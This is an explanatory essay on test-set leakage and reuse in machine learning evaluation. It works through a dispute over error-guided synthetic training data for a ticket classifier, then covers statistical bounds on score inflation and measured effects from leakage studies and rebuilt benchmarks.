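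A three-way split leaves small classes with few test messages. If a fifth of T13 went into the final test set, it would contribute 36 messages, each worth almost three percentage points of recall. No split of T13's 180 messages, including the original one, can measure its recall precisely, but a separate test set would at least have given an unbiased estimate for the system as a whole.

In the follow-up study, Xue and colleagues describe a split of this kind, with 60% of the messages for training, 20% for testing during optimisation and 20% for testing "outside the optimization process". But they don't specify in the main text which test portion produced the results in their tables.

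### Taking seeds only from training data

Jin and colleagues first reply that the reviewers misread the method. They point to three passages stating that seeds came from training data. They say that they knew from the start that leakage was a danger, and that they therefore built the tool to select areas of a plot instead of individual red dots.

This safeguard keeps test messages out of the prompts, so the language model can't imitate them directly. But test errors still influence which training messages become seeds, as they did when the clinic's developer chose the swollen-lips message.

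The authors also point out that each plot shows only two of the 20 dimensions. Messages that look close together on the plot may be far apart in the other 18, so new messages written from seeds in a red region need not resemble the misclassified ones. This is a good reason to expect less inflation than if the developers had used the test messages as seeds, but it doesn't justify expecting none.

The plots may also have revealed little information. For T13, choosing one class out of 15, one dimension out of 20 and one side of a line gives 600 possibilities, or a little over nine bits, which is about as much as a single total score on 1,000 examples could reveal. Nine bits isn't an upper limit, because the developers also chose where to draw the line, looked at other plots and could read the messages, but they clearly weren't copying the test labels.

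The paper is not entirely consistent about where the seeds come from. Jin and colleagues write that they "always select example messages from the training data". Yet the same section illustrates the language model with a T12 message in Spanish, a request to transfer a former employee's shared folders to another user. They describe this message as one of the red dots, which are test messages in their plots. They say that an existing model misclassified it and that it can serve as input for generating similar messages. A later passage suggests using a few scattered red messages as examples when they seem typical of real requests. Jin keeps both the rule and the illustration in his thesis.

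The illustration may have been meant only to show what the language model does, and the reported runs may all have followed the rule. The paper doesn't list the seeds for each run, so readers can't check. The illustration helps explain why a reviewer might have thought red dots were used as seeds. The main objection doesn't depend on this point, because test errors guided the choice of seeds even if every seed was a training message.

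### Teachers and pupils

The paper also compares its developers to teachers. A teacher uses a test to find a pupil's weak topics, then sets extra work on them. The teacher doesn't hand over the test questions, and nobody would call this overfitting.

This seems right as a description of how to help a pupil. The problem arises when the teacher gives the same test again and reports the new mark as a measure of what the pupil knows.

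Suppose a pupil is equally weak at ratios and percentages, but their test has six questions on ratios and none on percentages. The teacher sees the mistakes and assigns a week of work on ratios. The pupil learns about ratios and does much better when they retake the test. On a new test with three questions on each topic, the improvement would probably be smaller. The original test was used both to choose what the pupil studied and to measure how much they had learned, so their weakness at percentages affected neither the assigned work nor the retake score.

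Schools deal with this by using one test to guide teaching and another to award the final grade. In machine learning, the first is the validation set and the second is the sealed test set. The analogy is a good argument for error-guided data creation, and it also supports the split the reviewers asked for.

### Inspecting test results as normal practice

The broadest reply is that most machine learning work would be improper under the reviewers' standard. Jin and colleagues write that almost all experienced researchers and developers inspect test data and results, then use what they learn to change their models. Research on visualization tools for machine learning depends on this practice. Jin and colleagues add that active learning, in which developers choose new examples to label during training, would also be inappropriate if nobody could act on interim test results.

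They are right that many developers look at the results on whatever they call the test set. The reviewers wanted the developers to examine errors on a validation set instead. They didn't propose a ban on examining errors, which would be absurd. Active learning can work in the same way, with interim results guiding the choice of examples and a separate test set providing the final score.

Being common also doesn't make a practice's scores unbiased. As with the heavy reuse of public benchmarks, it may suggest that the bias is usually small, but it can't show how large the bias is for 45 messages about Ukraine.

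The authors have a better argument about comparisons. They accept that it is unfair to change only one of two similar methods after looking at test data. They think the problem is less serious when the methods are very different, such as a decision tree and a neural network, because developers normally use test results to optimise both. If both benefit to a similar degree, the difference between their scores may still be informative.

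By that standard, the comparison between guided and random seeds is unfair. In both kinds of run, the developers used the same type of classifier and had a language model generate the training data. The main intended difference was how they chose the seeds, and they used the locations of test errors only for the guided runs.

The comparison with the original classifier is less one-sided. The team had apparently spent months tuning that classifier with scores from the same test set, so its 82.1% may also be somewhat inflated. If so, subtracting one score from the other could cancel part of the inflation. It is unclear how much, because tuning settings and writing training data to target errors use test results in different ways.

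### What industry wants to know

In their last reply, the authors argue that people in industry rarely care which method is better in general and want to know whether a model can improve further. If human knowledge or observed information helps with that, they see no reason not to use it.

This argument is convincing for building the classifier. A company that has found 1,400 misclassified messages would be foolish to ignore them forever just because they came from the test set. It can study the errors, write new training data and even add the old test messages to the training set.

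But the company still has to measure the result on other messages. Jin and colleagues quote Inetum staff saying that some clients care only about certain classes and accept losses elsewhere to improve those. Such a client needs to know how large the gains and losses are. The first guided set for T13 gained six messages in that class but lost four in T15 and three in T14. If most of the six came from luck or leakage, the client might be making the other classes worse for little real improvement in T13.

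Inetum can also get fresh data more easily than most researchers, because its systems constantly receive new messages. Staff suggested that regular client feedback might allow monthly updates to the classifiers. The third reviewer's suggestion to test the classifier in later use would therefore suit an industrial team quite well.

### Whether the classifier improved, and whether this test shows it

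The two sides were partly answering different questions, so both could be right. Jin and colleagues mostly defended the claim that their method improves classifiers. The reviewers mostly argued that this test couldn't show how large the improvement was or whether it would carry over to new messages.

The classifier probably did improve on some of the small classes, since they had few training messages and adding realistic examples often helps in such cases. The gains in T14 and T15 were large, and each appeared with two different synthetic sets. It would be surprising if all of that improvement disappeared on new messages, especially if the seeds were training messages and the plots gave only rough guidance. The evidence for T13 is too weak to support the same conclusion.

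We can't determine from this test what share of the gains would remain. Repeating the procedure on the same 7,820 messages wouldn't help, because every repetition would have the same problem. The flaw in the test doesn't show that the method failed, since a classifier can improve a great deal even when the test used can't prove it.

Inetum could find out by freezing both classifiers and running them on new tickets that played no part in their development. Specialists would need to check the correct class for every ticket, including those on which the classifiers agree. This would give a useful overall comparison fairly quickly. T13, the class for messages about aid for Ukraine, would take longer because, at its share of the original data, another 45 examples would require almost 9,800 new tickets.

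## Calculating how far a reused test score can be wrong

Neither the published iGAiVA results nor arithmetic can establish how much of the gain would carry over to new tickets. But we can calculate an estimate of how much the score is inflated under stated assumptions, and an upper bound on that inflation. The estimate and the upper bound for the same project may differ by a factor of ten or more, so it matters which one a formula gives.

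### The best of twenty equally good classifiers

The simplest case involves no new training data. Suppose the clinic's developer trains 20 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 80%, scores them all on the same 1,000 test messages and reports the best result. No classifier is better than the others, so any amount by which the reported score exceeds 80% is inflation.

Each score has a standard error of 1.26 percentage points. If the classifiers make their mistakes independently, the scores behave like 20 separate draws from a normal distribution, and the highest of 20 such draws lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean:

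expected inflation = 1.87 × 1.26 ≈ 2.4 percentage points

The developer would typically report about 82.4% for a classifier that is right 80% of the time.

Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of five gains about 1.5 points, the best of 100 about 3.2 and the best of 1,000 about 4.1. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) shows that, in general, the best of k scores exceeds the mean by at most √(2 ln k) standard errors on average. For 20 candidates this bound is 3.1 points, somewhat above the actual 2.4, but it becomes nearly exact when k is very large.

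This is close to a worst case because it assumes that all candidates are equally good. Russo and Zou simulated a choice among 1,000 candidates, one of which was truly better, and the bias shrank as that candidate's advantage grew. With a large enough advantage, the same candidate scores highest on almost any sample, so luck hardly affects the choice. If one of the clinic's classifiers had a true accuracy of 85% and the other nineteen had 80%, the better one would score highest about 98% of the time, and its score would be nearly unbiased.

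### Why similar classifiers inflate less

Twenty versions of one classifier usually get many of the same messages wrong. If the test set happens to contain few hard messages, all 20 scores rise together. Picking the highest score adds no further error from this shared luck, because only luck that differs between versions can affect which one wins.

Suppose every pair of scores has the same correlation, ρ. The random error in each score then has a part shared by all the scores, with a fraction ρ of the variance, and an individual part with the remaining 1 − ρ. The shared part averages zero and doesn't affect which classifier wins, so it adds nothing to the expected inflation. The individual parts are independent, and their standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times that of the full error, so the expected inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent scores.

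*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how similar real models are by comparing 66 classifiers built for ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. It counted two classifiers as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. The average pair agreed on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on 62%.

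Two independent classifiers with 80% accuracy would agree on 68% of messages. If the clinic's classifiers agreed on 85%, as the ImageNet models did, the correlation between their scores would be (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. The expected inflation from picking the best of 20 would then fall from 2.4 points to 1.6. At 98% agreement, which is plausible for one method with slightly different settings, the inflation would be 0.6 points. In an extreme case, Roth found no detectable growth in inflation as a pool of algorithms with highly correlated errors grew from one to eleven.

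The developer who keeps the best of five batches of synthetic messages is in a similar position. The five classifiers share most of their training data, and if they agree on 95% of test messages, choosing the best one inflates the score by about 0.6 points, which is less than the standard error of a single score. Writing training data to correct particular test errors can inflate a score much more.

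### A model of error-guided training data

Three quantities are enough for a rough model. Let e be the classifier's error rate before the new data, f the share of inspected test errors that the new data fix, and c the share of errors on fresh examples that resemble the inspected ones. Assume that the new data fix the same share f of the fresh errors that resemble inspected ones, and none of the others. Then:

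apparent gain = e × f

true gain = e × f × c

inflation = e × f × (1 − c)

In a hypothetical case with e = 0.20, f = 0.6 and c = 0.25, the classifier starts with 200 errors on the 1,000 test messages. The new training data fix 120 of them, and the score rises from 80% to 92%. On 1,000 fresh messages, the old classifier would also make about 200 errors, but only 50 would resemble anything the developer had read. The new data would fix 30 of those, raising accuracy from 80% to 83%. The apparent gain of 12 points exceeds the true gain of 3 by 9 points, which is almost four times the inflation the developer would expect from picking the best of 20 independent classifiers.

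As c approaches 1, the inflation disappears. This best case for the practice is plausible. If nearly all the classifier's mistakes are on urgent messages in apologetic language, it will make the same kind of mistake on any other sample of messages, and training data that fix the mistakes on the test set will fix them elsewhere too. The developer's reported score would then be almost accurate, despite breaking the rule about test data.

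The value of c is low when the errors have little in common, for instance when one message misspells a drug's name, another quotes a hospital letter and a third has a wrong label. A language model can write training messages to match each error, and the test score will go up, but few new patients will write anything similar.

In the clinic's case the score rose from 80% to 85%, so the apparent gain is 5 points and the true gain, under this model, is 5c. The developer doesn't know c, but can roughly estimate it with the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed. The developer sorts the inspected errors into types, counts the errors that are the only one of their type, and divides that count by the total number of errors. The result estimates the chance that the next error will be of a type not yet seen. If 150 of the 200 errors are the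 only one of their type, that chance is about 0.75 and c is about 0.25. The estimate depends heavily on how broadly the developer defines the types, so it is useful as a warning but too unreliable for correcting a published score.

The model leaves out new errors. Training data aimed at apologetic urgent messages may teach the classifier to mark apologetic routine ones as urgent. Suppose this happens to 4% of the messages it used to get right, on both the test set and fresh data. That lowers accuracy by 0.8 × 4, or 3.2 points, on each. The apparent gain falls from 12 points to 8.8, while the true gain falls from 3 points to −0.2. This is the worst case the iGAiVA reviewer described.

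The calculation also leaves out predictions that change with any retraining. A classifier retrained with a different random seed and no new data might correct 30 of its 200 errors and make 30 new ones. The score would stay at 80%, but someone checking only the original errors would find 15% of them fixed. A fair value for f therefore requires a comparison with a classifier retrained without the targeted data. The assumption that new data never fix unfamiliar errors may also be too harsh, since more training data of any kind can help a classifier that had too little.

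### When each choice depends on earlier scores

In most real projects, a developer scores a classifier on the test set, changes something in response and scores it again, repeating this for weeks. How wrong the scores can be depends on whether the developer fixed the list of classifiers in advance or chose each one after seeing earlier scores.

The error is easiest to bound when the list of classifiers is fixed before any of them is tested. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard guarantee for k classifiers chosen independently of n test examples. The probability that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, a single score is within 4.3 points of the true value, 20 scores are all within 5.8 points, and a million scores are all within 9.4. The margin grows only with the square root of log k, so adding many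 more classifiers to the list widens it only slightly.

Tighter calculations allow even more reuse. For ImageNet's 50,000 test images, Mania and colleagues found that someone could score 257,397 fixed models of typical accuracy and still have 95% confidence that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for the models' similarity raised that number about fourfold.

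*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why this reasoning fails for adaptive choices. Correcting for a list of classifiers is easy when the list is known and doesn't depend on the test data. But when the developer chooses each classifier in response to earlier results, the list depends on the test data, and a different sample would have led to a different list. The paper also introduces a protective scoring method called Thresholdout.

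A score on 1,000 examples can take 1,001 values, and each might lead the developer to build a different classifier next. After 19 scores, the developer could have arrived at any of 1,001¹⁹ different classifiers, or about 10⁵⁷. Only 20 are built, but nobody could have known in advance which 20, so a guarantee has to cover all 10⁵⁷. Putting 10⁵⁷ into the formula in place of 20 widens the margin from 5.8 points to about 26. Mania and colleagues use the same count to derive the general rate.

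The contrast in rates goes back to Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. They show that someone who answers questions with plain averages over the data may need a sample that grows in proportion to the number of adaptive questions, where fixed questions would need only logarithmic growth. Turned round, and leaving out constants and smaller factors, the possible error for k questions on n examples grows like this:

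fixed in advance: √(log k / n)

chosen adaptively: √(k / n)

Going from 20 tests to 2,000 multiplies the first expression by about 1.6 and the second by 10.

An appendix to the 2014 paper gives an example in which pure noise produces the faster rate. An analyst has n records, each with d random measurements whose true average is zero. The analyst asks whether each measurement's average in the data is above or below zero, then adds or subtracts each measurement according to the answer to form one index. The index's true average is also zero. In the data, however, each measurement's average differs from zero by about 0.8/√n, and the chosen signs make all d errors positive, so they add up. After scaling the index to a standard size, the analyst sees an average of about 0.8 × √(d/n). With 1,000 records and 100 measurements, that average is 0.25, about eight standard errors from the true value,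 after 100 seemingly harmless questions.

### Raising a score by combining random guesses

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that does the same thing to a test score. They had in mind online competitions, where contestants submit predictions and see only a total score on hidden labels, and they propose a scoring rule called the Ladder to resist it. The attacker needs no model and never looks at an input. For a two-class test, the steps are:

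1. Fill in k answer sheets at random, with a coin toss for every label.
2. Submit each one and note its score.
3. Keep the sheets that scored 50% or better.
4. For each test example, give the answer that most of the kept sheets give.

A random answer sheet gets about half the labels right, with small variations. The attacker keeps the better-scoring half of the sheets, whose answers match the hidden labels slightly more often than chance. The advantage on any one of the n labels is only about 0.4/√n, but it grows when many sheets vote on each answer. With k sheets, the final sheet scores above 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n).

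With 1,000 test labels, this gives an expected score of about 57% after 100 guesses and 71% after 1,000. Submitting the best single guess would give 54% and 55%. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score. The attack raised that score well above chance, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about 50% because the attacker saw no information about them.

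Few developers would do this deliberately, but a milder form is common. A team that trains many models, keeps those with good test scores and combines their predictions by vote is following steps 3 and 4, starting from better predictions. Mania and colleagues make the same comparison.

The attack is weaker against an ordinary project, partly because a decent classifier leaves few labels in doubt. If the clinic's classifier reliably gets 700 messages right and does no better than a coin toss on the other 300, an attacker who knows which 300 they are can gain about 4 points in the total score from 100 guesses, compared with 7 when starting from nothing. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) therefore suggests reading n in these formulas as the number of hard examples.

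They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of scores needed to produce a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their best attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, used an existing model's predictions to narrow down the likely answers and still gained only about 3 points from 5,000 scores. They think a well-meaning practitioner is unlikely to do anything so elaborate by accident. An urgent-or-routine classifier has only two classes, so this result doesn't help the clinic.

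The √(k/n) rate therefore describes how much overfitting can happen, and replications of popular benchmarks have found much less. But the theory assumes that the developer sees only total scores. A single list of errors on a two-class test reveals every label, so a useful bound has to depend on how much the developer learns instead of how many tests they run.

### A ceiling based on information

Russo and Zou supply such a bound. For a score that averages n right-or-wrong results:

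expected bias ≤ √(I / (2n))

Here I is the mutual information between the test labels and the developer's final choice of classifier, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The formula requires I in nats, so a figure in bits has to be multiplied by about 0.69 first.

The bound comes from a more general one, σ√(2I), where σ describes the random spread of each candidate's score. For an average of n results that are each 0 or 1, σ is at most 1/(2√n), and substituting that value gives the formula above. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) extends the result to an unlimited range of possible models. This version covers performance on entirely new examples and counts information about the test inputs as well as the labels.

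Nobody can measure I directly from one project, but it can't exceed the information in what the developer saw. A message with N possible values carries at most ln N nats. A single score on 1,000 examples, reported to 0.1 points, has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most ln 1,001, or 6.9 nats, and the ceiling is √(6.9/2,000), or about 6 points.

The number of possible lists of 200 errors among 1,000 examples is the number of ways to choose 200 items from 1,000. Its natural logarithm is about 497, and √(497/2,000) is about 0.5, so the ceiling on how far the score can be wrong is about 50 percentage points.

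| What the developer learns from the test set | Most information with 1,000 examples | Ceiling with 1,000 examples | Ceiling with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 16 regions to target | 2.8 nats | 3.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Which of 20 classifiers scored best | 3.0 nats | 3.9 points | 1.2 points |
| One exact score | 6.9 nats | 5.9 points | 2.1 points |
| Which predictions were wrong, at 80% accuracy | About 500 nats | 50 points | 50 points |

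An upper bound of 50 points on the score's error guarantees almost nothing. If the retrained classifier scores 85%, the bound allows a true accuracy of 35%, which is worse than tossing a coin, though it doesn't suggest that this has happened. Reading the text of the messages reveals more than the list does, so the bound on how far the score can be from accuracy on new messages is even higher.

A larger test set lowers the first three ceilings but not the last, which applies when a team reads every test error. With ten times as many examples, the error list is ten times as long, and the extra information cancels the benefit of the extra data.

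All of these figures are upper bounds, so the actual error may be smaller. For the best of 20 classifiers, the bound is 3.9 points, while the direct calculation gave 2.4 for independent classifiers and 1.6 for similar ones. The gap is probably much wider for error lists, because a developer who reads 200 mistakes and writes 300 messages about apologetic patients has used very little of the information in the list.

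Only information about the accidents of one particular sample matters here. Russo and Zou make this point about data visualization. A plot might reveal every data point, but an analyst usually takes away only a few salient features, such as the number of clusters. If the clusters are real, almost any other sample would have shown the same number, so the analyst's choice carries almost no information about this sample and causes almost no bias. Similarly, a developer who concludes only that apologetic messages need work has leaked almost no information if any 1,000 messages would have led to that conclusion. This corresponds to c close to 1 in the model of error-guided data.

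The bound also shows why a small leak can matter for a small class. Suppose the iGAiVA developers' choices for the aid-for-Ukraine messages had at most the 600 possibilities counted earlier, or 6.4 nats. The bound is then 2 points for the overall score on 7,820 test messages, but about 27 points for recall on the 45 messages about Ukraine. That is about twice the 13-point gain the developers reported for that class, so the bound can't rule out that the whole gain was inflation.

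## Measured effects of leakage and test-set reuse

For a class with 45 messages, the theoretical ceiling of 27 points is too high to guarantee much. Researchers measure how wrong scores actually are by running the same project with and without a leak, or by scoring finished models on fresh examples. They have often done this for copied test rows and for models chosen by test score, but much less for training data aimed at test errors. The two closest experiments on such training data both used image classifiers.

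### Leaks in 2,047 tables of data

Roth ran by far the larger of two recent sets of paired comparisons, on 2,047 public two-class data sets with a median of about 1,900 rows. For each data set, Roth ran a correct workflow and a version with one deliberate leak. Both used the same split and random seed, so a systematic difference in score should come from the leak. The score was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

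Rescaling the columns before splitting the data, a mistake that textbooks warn about, changed the average AUC by 0.000. This leak uses no labels, and including a few hundred test rows barely changes a column's average. Using the test score to decide when to stop training added 0.008. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by test score added 0.040, and the score rose in 92% of the data sets.

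Part of that 0.040 is real improvement. Roth drew the ten configurations from a pool of nine random forests, five logistic regressions and five decision trees. The leaky workflow kept the one with the best test score, while the clean workflow picked one at random. If random forests suit a data set and decision trees don't, the leaky workflow will usually pick a forest and the clean one will often pick a tree. The forest would still be better on fresh data, and a developer could have found it with a validation set instead of the test set.

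To estimate how much of the gain is luck, Roth uses a second experiment that trains the same algorithm with ten different random seeds and reports the best result. The gain from choosing the best seed averaged 0.045, and all of it should be luck, because no seed should make a model truly better than another. From this, Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain from choosing configurations on data sets of around 2,000 rows, and about 10% on data sets of 10,000 rows.

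The direction makes sense, because the effect of luck shrinks as test sets grow, while real differences between algorithms don't. The percentages are less certain. In another of Roth's experiments, choosing the best of ten seeds gained only 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed. If the gain were 0.016 instead of 0.045, luck would account for about 40% of the 0.040.

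When the leaky workflow has only one configuration to choose from, both workflows pick one at random, so the average difference should be zero, but it was −0.021. Roth attributes this to noise in a single test score or to sampling fluctuation. But noise should cancel out over 2,047 data sets, and this result is about 25 standard errors from zero, so the two workflows probably differ in some other way too. The 0.040 is therefore a poor estimate of inflation, though it is a fair guide to how much better a report looks when someone picks by test score.

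The pattern was clearer when Roth added copies of test rows to the training data and compared six kinds of model. The table shows the average rise in AUC divided by its standard deviation across data sets, so a larger number means a more consistent effect.

| Model | 10% duplication | 30% duplication |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.78 | 0.86 |
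| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Decision tree | 1.11 | 1.38 |

The models at the bottom can memorise single rows. An unrestricted decision tree can keep splitting until it reproduces the label of every training row. A nearest-neighbour model stores the rows themselves, so the nearest neighbour of a copied test row is its own copy. Logistic regression has one weight per column, which gives it little capacity to memorise any single row. The gap in plain AUC between decision trees and logistic regression grew from 0.011 at 5% duplication to 0.064 at 30%. A leak can therefore badly distort a comparison between two models even if it barely affects one of them.

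### A smaller study with similar results

Sharma ran 600 paired comparisons across five leaks, eight data sets, three kinds of model and five random splits. Sharma reports AUC in points of 0.01, and the table uses that scale for both studies.

| Leak | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling columns before the split | 0.0 | −0.01 |
| Replacing categories with their average label, test labels included | +2.1 | +2.42 |
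| Choosing input columns with the help of test labels | +0.1, or +1.8 with many columns per row | +1.93 |
| Copying test rows into the training data | +1.3 to +2.6 in flexible models, at 10% duplication | +1.52, copying 20% of test rows |

The two studies agree more closely than one might expect, given how different their data sets are. On column selection, Roth found an effect similar to Sharma's in data sets with many columns for their number of rows, and almost none in ordinary ones. This pattern is expected, because Sharma added between 150 and 300 columns of pure noise to each data set and kept the best 25 columns, and with so many columns, some are likely to seem to predict the labels by chance.

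Target encoding replaces a category with its average label, such as a postcode with the share of messages from it that are urgent. To isolate the leak, Sharma added a random category with no connection to the labels, so it could improve results only through leakage. When each category had about five rows, a test row's own label made up roughly a fifth of the average that the model received for it. In a follow-up with logistic regression alone, the inflation was larger when fewer rows shared an average, at 5.87 points with two rows per category and 0.61 points with fifty.

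Sharma's averages come from only eight data sets, and one of them, a survey about extramarital affairs, accounts for about half of the total inflation from target encoding. Its score rose by 9.79 points. Without it, the average inflation falls from 2.42 points to about 1.4. Five of the eight data sets had a clean AUC above 0.95, which left little room for any leak to raise the score.

In both studies, leaks of test labels or copied test rows had much larger effects than leaks of inputs alone. This is a reason to worry about label information, but neither study tested error-guided data. Their results therefore can't tell us how much label information leaks when a developer writes training data based on something remembered from the test errors, such as that patients apologise.

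### Image classifiers tested on their own seeds

Software testing researchers often retrain a classifier on images it gets wrong, or on altered versions of them, and call this model repair. In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of using the same images to create the new training data and to compute the final score.

The researchers started with published classifiers for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photos in ten classes. They used an automatic rule to select seed images. One such rule, neuron coverage, favours images that activate more of the network. They then trained each classifier further on the seeds and on adversarial versions of them, made by changing the pixels slightly to cause mistakes. The table shows accuracy on unaltered photos when the researchers used neuron coverage to select the seeds.

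| Classifier | Before repair | Extra adversarial training, no selected seeds | Repaired, scored on other images | Repaired, scored on its seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 86.5% | 75.1% | 81.7% |
| Engstrom | 87.0% | 89.4% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| Carmon | 89.7% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Gowal28 | 87.5% | 90.3% | 85.9% | 99.5% |

Ghamizi and colleagues highlight a "jump" in the Carmon classifier's accuracy from 88% to 95.2%. Both figures are for repaired classifiers, the first scored without the leak and the second with it. The original classifier scored 89.7%, so the repair lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on a fair test but seemed to raise it by 5.5 points with the leak.

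The second baseline, extra adversarial training without any specially selected images, took the same classifier to 90.7%, so the selection rule did worse than no rule. This was true of all twelve combinations of three selection rules and four classifiers for which results with and without the leak are available. When the score came from the seeds, seven of the twelve repaired classifiers beat the baseline. The leak added 2 to 14 points of accuracy and in several cases made a harmful method look successful.

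These figures are probably too high for the clinic's kind of leak, because the classifiers also trained on the seeds themselves. The 99.5% score on Gowal28's seeds looks like memorisation. The experiment can't separate the effects of copying and steering. The selection rules also picked images that seemed likely to expose weaknesses, and nobody looked for a pattern in confirmed errors.

### New photos aimed at old mistakes

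Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Debugging*, came closer to separating the two. They tested a standard ImageNet classifier on 1,600 images from one part of a rebuilt ImageNet test set, covering 160 classes that even good models find hard. The classifier got 1,031 wrong. For each misclassified image, they picked 46 similar-looking photos from about 950,000 Flickr photos, using only those collected by searching for the correct class name. They added these 47,426 photos to the training data and retrained the classifier.

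They had already discarded any Flickr photo that looked too much like a test image, so copies of test images shouldn't explain the results. They then scored the new classifier on the 1,031 mistakes that had guided the search and on 719 mistakes from other images, which played no part in it. For comparison, they trained another classifier with the same number of photos picked at random from the same classes.

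| Training data | Correct on the mistakes that guided the search | Correct on other mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet and random photos | 16.8% | 20.2% |
| ImageNet and photos similar to the mistakes | 36.3% | 29.6% |

The zeros occur because both groups contain only images that the first classifier got wrong. The random photos are a baseline for how many of these mistakes disappear after retraining with more photos of any kind. Targeted photos added 19.5 points over that baseline on the mistakes that guided the search and 9.5 on the others. Slightly under half of the benefit carried over, which corresponds to a c of about 0.48 in the model of error-guided data, where c is the share of fresh errors that resemble the inspected ones. Three other ways of measuring visual similarity gave shares between about 34% and 51%.

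The difference is also large for ordinary accuracy. On the 1,600 images that supplied the mistakes, accuracy rose from 35.6% to 54.1%, a gain of 18.5 points. On 1,668 other images from the same classes, it rose from 56.9% to 63.9%, a gain of 7 points. Reporting only the first gain, though accurate for those images, would mislead readers about how much the classifier improved overall.

The two groups of images came from different parts of the rebuilt test set. The second part was easier, which left fewer mistakes to fix, and possibly mistakes of a different kind, so the figure of about half is only a rough guide. The figure also comes from photos found by a search program. Data from a person who reads 200 messages and notices one broad pattern may carry over much better, and data from a language model that imitates each message closely may carry over less well.

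Other studies support the finding that error-guided data can help on examples nobody inspected. *EvalTree* (2025) describes a method that sorts a language model's results by topic, finds the weak topics and has another model write training questions about them. The evaluation used one set of questions to find the weak topics and a separate set to measure the gain. On benchmarks in mathematics and data-science programming, models trained on the targeted questions did better than models trained on the same number of questions about the benchmark's general subject. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), researchers divided misclassified images between the training data and a new test set. Accuracy on the original test set also rose slightly.

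Neither result measures how inflated the score would have been on the errors that guided the new data. Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment: split a test set at random, write new training examples from the errors in one half, and compare the gains on both halves. A control group would add the same amount of untargeted data. No published experiment seems to have done exactly this for a text classifier.

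### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

The evidence on reusing total scores is much more reassuring. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Every model they tried scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original. They concluded that test-set reuse was not the main cause. They thought the new images were slightly harder and that the models handled the difference poorly. Roth and other papers nevertheless cite the drop as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the original scores.

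If developers had gradually fitted their models to the old test set, part of each gain on it should have disappeared on the new one. Instead, models that scored higher on the old test set led by at least as much on the new one. A similar pattern had already appeared with CIFAR-10. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) reports that accuracy fell by 4 to 15 points on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, and that better models generally lost less.

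Singla and colleagues' figures also fit this explanation, although they collected them for another purpose. Their original classifier scored 76.5% on the old ImageNet test set, 63.7% on the part of the rebuilt set that supplied the mistakes, and 76.1% on the remaining rebuilt images. Recht and colleagues had chosen most of the remaining images because human annotators agreed more closely on what they showed. Both groups of images were new, so a drop caused by reuse should have appeared in both. Easier images could be hiding some inflation from reuse in the second group, but the rule for choosing images can move accuracy by 12 points on its own.

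*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) tried to rule out a difference between the old and new images by adding about half of the rebuilt test set to the training data and testing the retrained model on the rest. Accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another, which the researchers took as evidence against a large difference. This evidence is less convincing because they added only 1,010 images to 50,000, probably too few to teach a model much about a new kind of image.

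Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison. Contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see their score on one part of the hidden test data. Their score on a second part, revealed only at the end, decides the final ranking. Both parts usually come from the same pool of data, so there is less reason to worry that one is harder. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, also in 2019, compared the two scores across more than a hundred competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

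Part of the explanation is that Mania and colleagues found ImageNet models to be similar to one another, which limits how much luck can raise the score of the model someone picks as best. Large test sets also reduce the effect of luck.

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) found that most papers on models that learn to measure the similarity between images had no validation set. Researchers checked test accuracy at regular intervals during training and reported the best figure. The paper argues that this casts doubt on the field's steady rise in accuracy. Part of the rise could come from researchers searching a little more thoroughly, with each new paper, for the point in training with the highest test accuracy.

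### Why these results don't excuse reading test errors

A Kaggle contestant sees only a total score, while the clinic's developer had the text and correct labels of 200 misclassified messages. The low inflation on Kaggle is therefore weak evidence of how much scores inflate when a developer reads the errors.

ImageNet is a less obvious case because its commonly used test images have public labels, so researchers could study individual mistakes, and some surely did. But most of the models in these comparisons were trained on the same fixed images, and their developers changed only the architecture, the training procedure or the settings. Such changes are an imprecise way to correct particular mistakes, because a change that corrects the prediction for one test image is likely to affect thousands of others. Adding 46 training photos that resemble a misclassified snake is far more precise.

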